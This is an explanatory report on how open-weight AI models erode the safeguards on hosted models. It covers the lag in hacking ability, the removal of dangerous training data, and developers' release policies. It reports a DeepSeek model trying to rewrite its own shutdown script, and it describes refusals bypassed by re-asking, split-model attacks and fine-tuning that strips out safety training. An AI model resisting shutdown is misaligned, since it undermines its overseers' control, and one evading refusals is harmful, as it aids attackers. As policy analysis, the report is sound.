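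Developers' threat reports, which describe misuse they have caught, can't show whether attackers move to the weakest model either. Anthropic can describe what a group did with Claude until it closed the group's account, but it can't see where the group went next. Someone who runs a downloaded model has no account for the developer to monitor. The companies that monitor their users most closely also find the most misuse, so published cases probably overstate the share of attackers who stay with well-guarded models.

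None of these cases shows a particular attacker leaving one model because it refused and succeeding with another. Some attackers probably do this, because switching is easy and at least some hackers appear to consider safeguards when choosing a model, but we don't know how many. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that the Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models before release, which may provide a better test. If the groups that TeamT5 and CrowdStrike follow keep using older models or turn to other developers, that would be much stronger evidence that such measures affect which models attackers use.

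### Using two models together

The weakest-link formula leaves out attackers who split a job between models. Researchers have found that a person can combine a strong, guarded model with a weak, unguarded one to complete harmful tasks that neither would complete alone.

This weakens one of the formula's more reassuring results, that a badly guarded model stops mattering if it cannot do the task. If model A in the example can do the part of the work that B refuses, it still lowers the protection even though it could never carry out the attack alone. A lax developer well behind the frontier could then add to the danger from the most capable models.

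Better refusals at B would not solve this, because each request to B may be harmless on its own. Monitoring accounts would help only partly, because B's developer would see only what the attacker did with B.

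## How long do one developer's safeguards last before an open-weight model catches up?

A hosted model's safeguards keep an ability from attackers only while they can't get it more easily elsewhere. That protection mostly ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The open-weight lag is the time between a hosted model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it in a given field.

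Suppose one company releases a hosted model in January that can write working attacks on web browsers, and another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model in June. From June on, the first model's refusals stop only people who will not or cannot switch, for example because they lack the hardware to run the second one. The first company's safeguards can therefore hold off a well-equipped attacker for at most five months. They may fail sooner if someone finds a jailbreak or another company releases a comparable hosted model with weak safeguards.

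Each ability has its own lag. If the first company releases a better model in April, the June publication does not affect the safeguards on abilities that only the April model has. As long as hosted models stay ahead, their safeguards limit access to some abilities that open-weight models lack, though those abilities change each year.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the lag by giving many models the same tests and finding the earliest hosted model that scored at least as high as a newly published open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it scored the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1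 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which was published on 1 December.

This method shows how old the matching hosted model is, but not how far ahead the best one is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a related index, the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The change from three months to four is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 152, with a likely range of 148 to 159. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5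 scored 158 three days after K2.6 came out, so K2.6's range would allow a lag of anywhere from zero to eight months. Some of the uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, which would make comparisons between them more reliable than this range suggests.

The choice of test matters at least as much. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line in June to the shrinking lag on one Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model matched the level hosted models had reached 93 days earlier.

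Any fixed set of tests can mislead over a long period. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that every test belongs to a particular era. Once open-weight and closed models both score near the top of an old test, its scores no longer show the gap between them. Developers can also prepare for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But private tests may exaggerate it, because researchers sometimes run open-weight models through outside hosting companies whose copies perform worse than the originals.

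Lags also vary by field. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. But Semgrep researchers found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model at spotting one common kind of website flaw, SC Media UK reports. A general index can't show how long safeguards on hacking or biology will last, so those fields need their own tests.

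### The lag in hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with that of older hosted models in two ways. The first comparison used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with no security training, and the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

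The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps it completed.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks: equal to | Network attack: equal to | Cost per short task, against the hosted model it equalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $6.12 against $15.17 |
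| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $0.28 against $12.50 |

AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Strictly, DeepSeek's result on the network attack implies a lag of at least seven months, since the model did worse than one that was already seven months old. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests.

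The costs are for tasks that both models solved every time. They matter because an attacker who can run a model for 28 cents can afford to try many targets. However, the costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability. A criminal group that spent weeks adapting one model to its work might get better results from it. AISI also warns that its figures apply only to hacking, so they can't be used to estimate how long safeguards on biology will last.

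Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability shows a similar lag. On 16 October, the top open-weight model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, matched the level hosted models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The lag in hacking therefore seems longer than the lag in general ability.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the final stage, in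 which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws.

On the same 32-step network attack that the UK AISI had used before, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The UK AISI and CAISI testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real network would be harder.

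The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. They did not need to do this for K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. An ordinary attacker in July could therefore choose between a weaker model that would attempt these tasks and stronger models with filters meant to block them.

### Has an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

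Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. The head of Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities said it could find tens of thousands of flaws and write the code to exploit them, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It solved 73% of the expert-level hacking challenges in AISI's tests, The Decoder reports. If open-weight models trail by AISI's range of four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, between October 2026 and April 2027.

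By early December, almost eight months after Mythos Preview's announcement, no independent test had publicly shown an open-weight model to match it in hacking. Of the nearest candidates, Kimi K3 could not complete any exploits on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months, which puts it level with models from around the weeks just before Mythos Preview appeared if the lag is counted back from Epoch AI's October study, or from February or earlier if it is counted from GLM-5.3's release, which came no later than August.

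Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived inside the predicted window and is the strongest open-weight model in general ability, but Moonshot had reduced its hacking skill. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from its training data and exercises. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. No outsider has confirmed either score. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, advises treating the announcement as a product launch, though he finds its account of the reduction unusually frank. K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3, so it may be closer to Mythos Preview than anyone outside the company has shown.

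The answer also depends on what counts as matching. AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for software flaws, gave eight models the passage of code containing a FreeBSD operating system bug that Anthropic had showcased. All eight noticed the bug, including small open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Recognising a flaw in a passage that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system and then exploiting it, so this result is weak evidence that the open-weight models have the ability that worried Anthropic.

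GLM-5.3 has come closer to a real attack. In a study Epoch AI published on 29 October, the model examined security fixes that Firefox's developers had made public but not yet sent to users. It worked out what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click a link. Working from a fix is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look, but it would be enough for many criminals.

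The estimate of four to seven months was probably too short for Mythos Preview. AISI had cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Before that jump, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months, and the two models far exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A lag measured during steady progress may underestimate how long others need to catch up after a sudden advance. An open-weight model may also have matched Mythos Preview already, without anyone having published the test.

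A hosted rival caught up much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Anthropic was still limiting its model to selected organisations, while OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 with safeguards. From then on, keeping this level of hacking ability from attackers depended on both companies.

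Hosted models have also improved since April. In December, AISI described a simulated company network that it had hardened with an American security firm, without planting any route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. If the lag of four to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open-weight model could do the same between January and April 2027. Judging by Mythos Preview, that looks like the early end of the possible range.

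### What could shorten or lengthen the lag

An open-weight developer can catch up faster by distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the research that created it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way from Anthropic's Fable. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

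The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3's hacking ability lags so far behind its general ability. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, a hosted model's safeguards not only block attackers but also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to other models, though the evidence for this is thin. Moonshot's unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro did well on the company's hacking test after training on material that Moonshot later removed, which suggests that developers have other ways to teach these skills.

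Training with less computation also helps open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, released five months earlier, is about eleven times as high, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. GPT-5 scored only about two points higher. Distillation may account for part of the difference in computation, and better training methods for the rest.

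Shortages of advanced chips, by contrast, tend to lengthen the lag. The United States has tightened its rules on data centres in other Asian countries that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and that developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy. The journalist projects that Chinese models' lag could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine. However, K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag came after some of these pressures had begun.

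Open-weight developers can also choose to stay behind for longer in a dangerous field. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim would still allow it to publish the most dangerous model that anyone can download, as long as the best hosted models stayed ahead in cyber capability.

### Abilities that stay inside the laboratory

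Published estimates of the lag compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company tests a model for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the open-weight developer is ten months behind in what it can build, but the safeguards on the public model last only four months. A developer deciding how much to spend on filters needs the four-month figure, while the ten-month figure is more useful to a government estimating how quickly a rival could build such a model.

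Restricted releases also make the starting date unclear. Raschka's method leaves out models that only selected organisations can use, such as Mythos Preview. It therefore measures the lag for Mythos Preview's abilities from when a comparable model goes on general sale, although some outsiders could use those abilities earlier.

Open-weight developers have private models too. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro in its own apps from 24 October, 11 days before it published the weights. It had also trained the unreleased version that scored 90.5% on its hacking test. If Moonshot released that version or someone stole it, the lag in hacking ability could shrink in a day without any new research.

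## What becomes of safeguards when a developer publishes its weights?

A developer that hosts its model can strengthen weak safeguards later and search its logs for people who have already misused it, but it can do neither for copies that people run themselves from published weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call publication one-directional, because a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. Z.ai, which publishes its own weights, developed the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is therefore has a reason to host it first.

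A published model can also become more dangerous after release. Other people can train it further or connect it to better tools, and a technique discovered in 2027 will work on weights published in 2026.

### What the developer loses

The publisher can't see how people use downloaded copies, and some offenders value this. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights sexual abuse images of children, has observed that people who make such images with AI prefer open models. The models run offline, where nobody moderates them. Making these images is a different crime from the attacks that frontier developers guard against most strictly, but the foundation's observation is better evidence than the hacking cases that some offenders choose a model because nobody is watching.

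Developers who publish a model's weights can forbid harmful uses in its licence, but they can rarely enforce the terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

Published weights do not include the filters that a developer runs on its own servers. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance, reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that a business running an open-weight model may have to supply such controls itself. They also advise checking a digital signature to confirm that a downloaded file matches the original, because somebody may have altered the copy and weakened its safeguards. This advice helps a hospital that wants a safe assistant, but an attacker will leave the filters out and may prefer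 the altered copy.

Most attackers don't need to train away a published model's refusals, because other people have already done it. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had deliberately trained to have no safeguards. In the weakest-link formula, the cost of getting past an open-weight model's safeguards therefore drops to roughly the cost of finding and running an altered copy. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest models is concentrated among well-funded attackers, because these models take a great deal of computing power and skill to run and retrain.

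Hosted models can have the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined the safety training of one of OpenAI's hosted models for less than 20 cents, using the service that lets customers adapt it. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more basic vulnerability in place. The comparison is limited, because OpenAI could screen what customers do with that service or withdraw it.

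### Testing the worst case

A developer that publishes its weights cannot correct its mistakes after release, so the tests it runs beforehand matter more. Earlier publishers had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a version that an attacker has retrained. OpenAI ran a more realistic test before it published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, deliberately training the larger one to be as capable as possible of biological and cyber harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and appears to have been the first study of its kind.

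The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to the web, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared the results with o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable hosted models. For biology, they used a copy of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from it with jailbreaks.

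| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on the rest | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Four biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
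| Simulated network attacks | Both failed every one without hints | Not compared |

The biology version improved mainly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It beat the human experts on written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, but scored below them at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved. It handled long tasks badly, for example by wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

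According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both findings supported the decision to publish.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and they did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. However, they also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so those models' worst case is probably worse than the comparison suggests. In that case, gpt-oss would add less risk than it appears to.

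The choice of o3 as a yardstick is also open to question, because OpenAI rated o3 below High but was already treating a newer hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Since the retrained gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, its margin of safety was probably no larger than o3's. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release, although SecureBio took part in some of the testing.

If publishers judge each model only against what is already available, a series of slightly more dangerous releases can reach a level of danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and recommend that publishers also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

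The result also does not carry over to newer models. Without hints, no version of gpt-oss could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks. About a year later, Kimi K3 got, on average, roughly halfway through AISI's network attack. The two tests differ, but a worst-case study of a model like K3 might well be less reassuring.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned the dangerous material, removing its refusals gives an attacker little. The attacker has to teach it the material, which takes data, money and skill. Some developers therefore remove such material from the data before training.

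Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to work better than trying to make refusals permanent. According to Casper, the best methods that developers apply after a model's initial training withstand only a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. In 2025, he and researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford found that removing material on biological hazards from the training data improved resistance about tenfold, to perhaps a couple of thousand steps at best. That should delay an amateur much more than a well-equipped laboratory. Casper calls the result a proof of concept. Developers would still have to find nearly all the dangerous material in an enormous amount of text without discarding much that is harmless.

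Removing only some of the biology data from a model's training may achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not cut in this way. A model with web access may still be able to find and use papers it never saw in training, since browsing was one of the main reasons the biology version of gpt-oss improved.

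The most concrete figures on hacking come from Moonshot and are unverified. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's test, against 90.5% for the version without data removal. The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, but the model could still do most of it. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot had tried to preserve general coding skills.

Hacking ability is probably harder to remove from a model than biology knowledge, because much of hacking is ordinary programming applied to somebody else's system. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was mostly because it lacked general skill at long tasks rather than specialised knowledge. As developers improve that skill, hacking ability is likely to rise too, even in a model that has seen little hacking material. This may be why K3.1 Pro did better than K3.

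Moonshot's scores also measure the model as the company trained it. An attacker could train K3.1 Pro further on hacking material, and the scores do not show how much of the lost ability would return, or how quickly. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method can eliminate the risk.

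### Chinese developers become more cautious

Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, the model it released on 4 November. It kept training material on finding and fixing software flaws but left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses, according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Some of the omitted material is also useful to defenders, since many companies hire specialists to break into their systems before criminals do. Tencent reported that its security testers found no sign of increased risk and that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Once it publishes the finished model's weights, along with a promised report on its safety tests, outsiders will be able to retrain the model and see how well these limits hold.

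Alibaba went further with Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November. It removed data meant to build attack skills, added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and kept the weights private, as Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. But it promised to make smaller versions available soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Z.ai made a smaller change before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Ding and Anderson describe no similar step by DeepSeek.

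Tencent cited the safety risks of advanced cyber and biological abilities as its reason. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would be great enough to do real harm. China's commerce ministry had proposed in October to ban exports of some AI hacking tools, so the companies' caution may also partly be an effort to get ahead of the law.

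Alibaba's reasons for withholding Qwen4-Max's weights are less clear, because it also had commercial motives. It had kept its top models closed in the spring, a change that OODA Loop's *Alibaba Unveils Third Closed-Source AI Model in Focus on Profit* linked to its wish to earn more from them. In August, Qwen3.8-Max became the first model in Alibaba's top tier with downloadable weights, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, though the published version handled only text. Withholding Qwen4-Max's weights is therefore partly a return to Alibaba's earlier practice. A company that withholds weights for profit might publish them again when that suits its business, even if doing so is dangerous.

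### The case for publishing, and the replies

Tse and colleagues want strict checks on the most capable open-weight models, but they also list many benefits of publishing weights. Outsiders can check the developer's claims about a published model, and testers can attack it with the same tools that criminals would use. A developer could preserve part of this benefit by giving the weights privately to selected researchers, but it would then choose its own examiners and would probably leave out some who might have found something embarrassing.

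Open weights also help defenders. A small company or public agency can run the model on its own machines to look for software flaws, without waiting for a developer's approval. Moonshot argues that this lets more organisations secure their software, including older systems that receive little attention. By contrast, most of the world's defenders had no access to Mythos Preview.

When a developer publishes its weights, attackers get the model on the same day as defenders. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to every user, while an attacker needs only one user who has not yet installed it. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users. Defenders gain most if they get the ability first, which a developer can arrange with a hosted model by giving them early access.

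Another argument for publishing weights is that it spreads power. If only a few companies control the most capable models, they can set prices, decide who gets access and leave countries dependent on them. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Most countries cannot train frontier models, but they can download smaller ones and adapt them to their needs. Open weights also let new companies compete without paying for the initial training.

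These benefits are real, but they depend on companies that can change their minds, as Alibaba did. They also come mostly from smaller models, because few schools or ministries could run one with trillions of parameters. If a rule banned publishing weights only for the models most capable of serious harm, much of this benefit would remain. The loss would be greater in security work, where defenders want the strongest model they can get.

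Gomes also argues that restriction can backfire. People who lose access to open models may turn to unofficial channels or to foreign providers with less oversight, where nobody can audit what they do. He cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls. Both cases show people getting around bans, but neither involves people who chose a less safe model after being denied another model's weights, so the evidence for his claim is indirect.

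Publishing a carefully made model is more likely to help ordinary users than to hinder attackers. A business may choose it over a carelessly made one and so run less risk of accidents. But publishing another model cannot raise the minimum in the weakest-link formula, because an attacker who already had an easier option still has it. It can lower the minimum if the new model is more capable than the other unguarded ones. Where an equally capable unguarded model is already available, publication may make little difference to attackers.

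Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, in which developers would open each model only as far as evidence of its safety allows. Tse and colleagues would set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a publisher cannot rely on filters or account checks. For now, each developer sets its own limits, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

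## Do developers lower their own standards when a rival does?

When one company releases a model that others would have held back, it can lead them to lower their own standards. Some developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with less protection. Others judge a model partly by how much danger it adds to what people can already get, so each rival's release makes the next one easier to justify. A lax developer can therefore give attackers an easier model to misuse and also give careful developers a reason to relax their safeguards.

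### What the policies allow

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 post introducing version 2 of its policy, OpenAI said it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), it would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed. It would then have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", which in the framework means more protective than the rival's. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

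These conditions restrict OpenAI less than they seem to. In the earlier example, the safeguards of developers A, B and C cost $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to defeat. If C had OpenAI's clause, it could point to A and weaken its own safeguards until they cost $101 to defeat, and they would still be more protective than A's. C could also argue that the overall risk had not risen, because an attacker could already get the same help for $100.

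OpenAI would judge all of this itself. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, as The Decoder notes, and a board committee oversees it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism soon after OpenAI announced it.

Anthropic had a similar clause. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains that the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without them. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Mengesha welcomes open, conditional commitments but objects that this one only relaxes a promise, without reducing harm. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced the policy with a third version. The company no longer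 promises to pause development whenever its safeguards are inadequate, because it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Google DeepMind stated its condition more loosely. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not define when this would apply or promise to announce it.

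Meta's framework depends on rivals in another way. In the extracts that METR collected, Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If another company releases a model that makes the same attack possible, Meta's model may no longer meet the threshold, although the model has not changed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind rate models against fixed baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline that excludes generative AI. A rival's release does not change either rating, though it may affect which safeguards the company then requires.

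None of these companies appears to have announced using such a clause. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so it probably has not used its clause. It has had at least one plausible occasion to use it, when Moonshot published the weights of the poorly guarded Kimi K3 in July 2026.

OpenAI instead tightened its practices that summer. In August it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and strengthening its monitoring throughout development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI was reacting mainly to the growing abilities of its own models, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would respond to a careless rival. But it shows that a company will sometimes accept a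 large overhead that its competitors may not have.

A company can also relax its standards without a rival clause, by rewriting its policy as Anthropic did. But the clause matters legally in California, where large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer with a rival clause in its framework could weaken its safeguards and still comply, while one without it would have to change its framework first.

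### DeepSeek's policy for publishing weights

DeepSeek had no published policy on severe risks when METR made its count in December 2025. It published a 12-page summary of one on 3 December 2026. The previous July, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly told investors that DeepSeek would open even its most powerful models. Under the new policy it may keep some of them private.

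DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control, for example when a model copies itself. For each, it compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. It then uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers.

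| Tier | The model's ability in the field | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading hosted ones | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, steps to reduce the risk, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
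| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

The red lines mark levels of danger that DeepSeek will not accept. The company sets the tier separately for each field, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out, so a model with middling general ability could still be in L3 for hacking.

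DeepSeek's approval to offer a model on its website does not authorise publishing the weights for download, which is a separate decision, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will test models with its server-side filters switched off before publishing any weights, although ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists these tests as a condition only for L2. Concordia AI recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

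If DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the ethics committee must have at least seven members, from teams including management, security, legal, product and operations. The committee may also invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires its testing teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases, but some committee members will come from departments with an interest in releasing the model.

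Outsiders will find it hard to check the committee's decisions because DeepSeek's red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, with no numerical limits, and the company does not promise to publish its full analyses of the safety margin. It will, however, state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it published the weights. This is a marked improvement on V3.2, released in December 2025, whose documentation mentioned no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised that omission. The new policy may also be better than the usual Chinese practice. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

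The comparisons make a model's tier depend on what other companies release. Suppose DeepSeek's policy had been in force in July 2026, and DeepSeek measured hacking with ExploitBench and had a model scoring 28%. GLM-5.2 was then the highest-scoring open-weight model, at 24%, so DeepSeek's model would have been in L2 and needed the committee's approval. On 27 July Moonshot published Kimi K3, which scored 32%. From that day DeepSeek could have published its model as L1.

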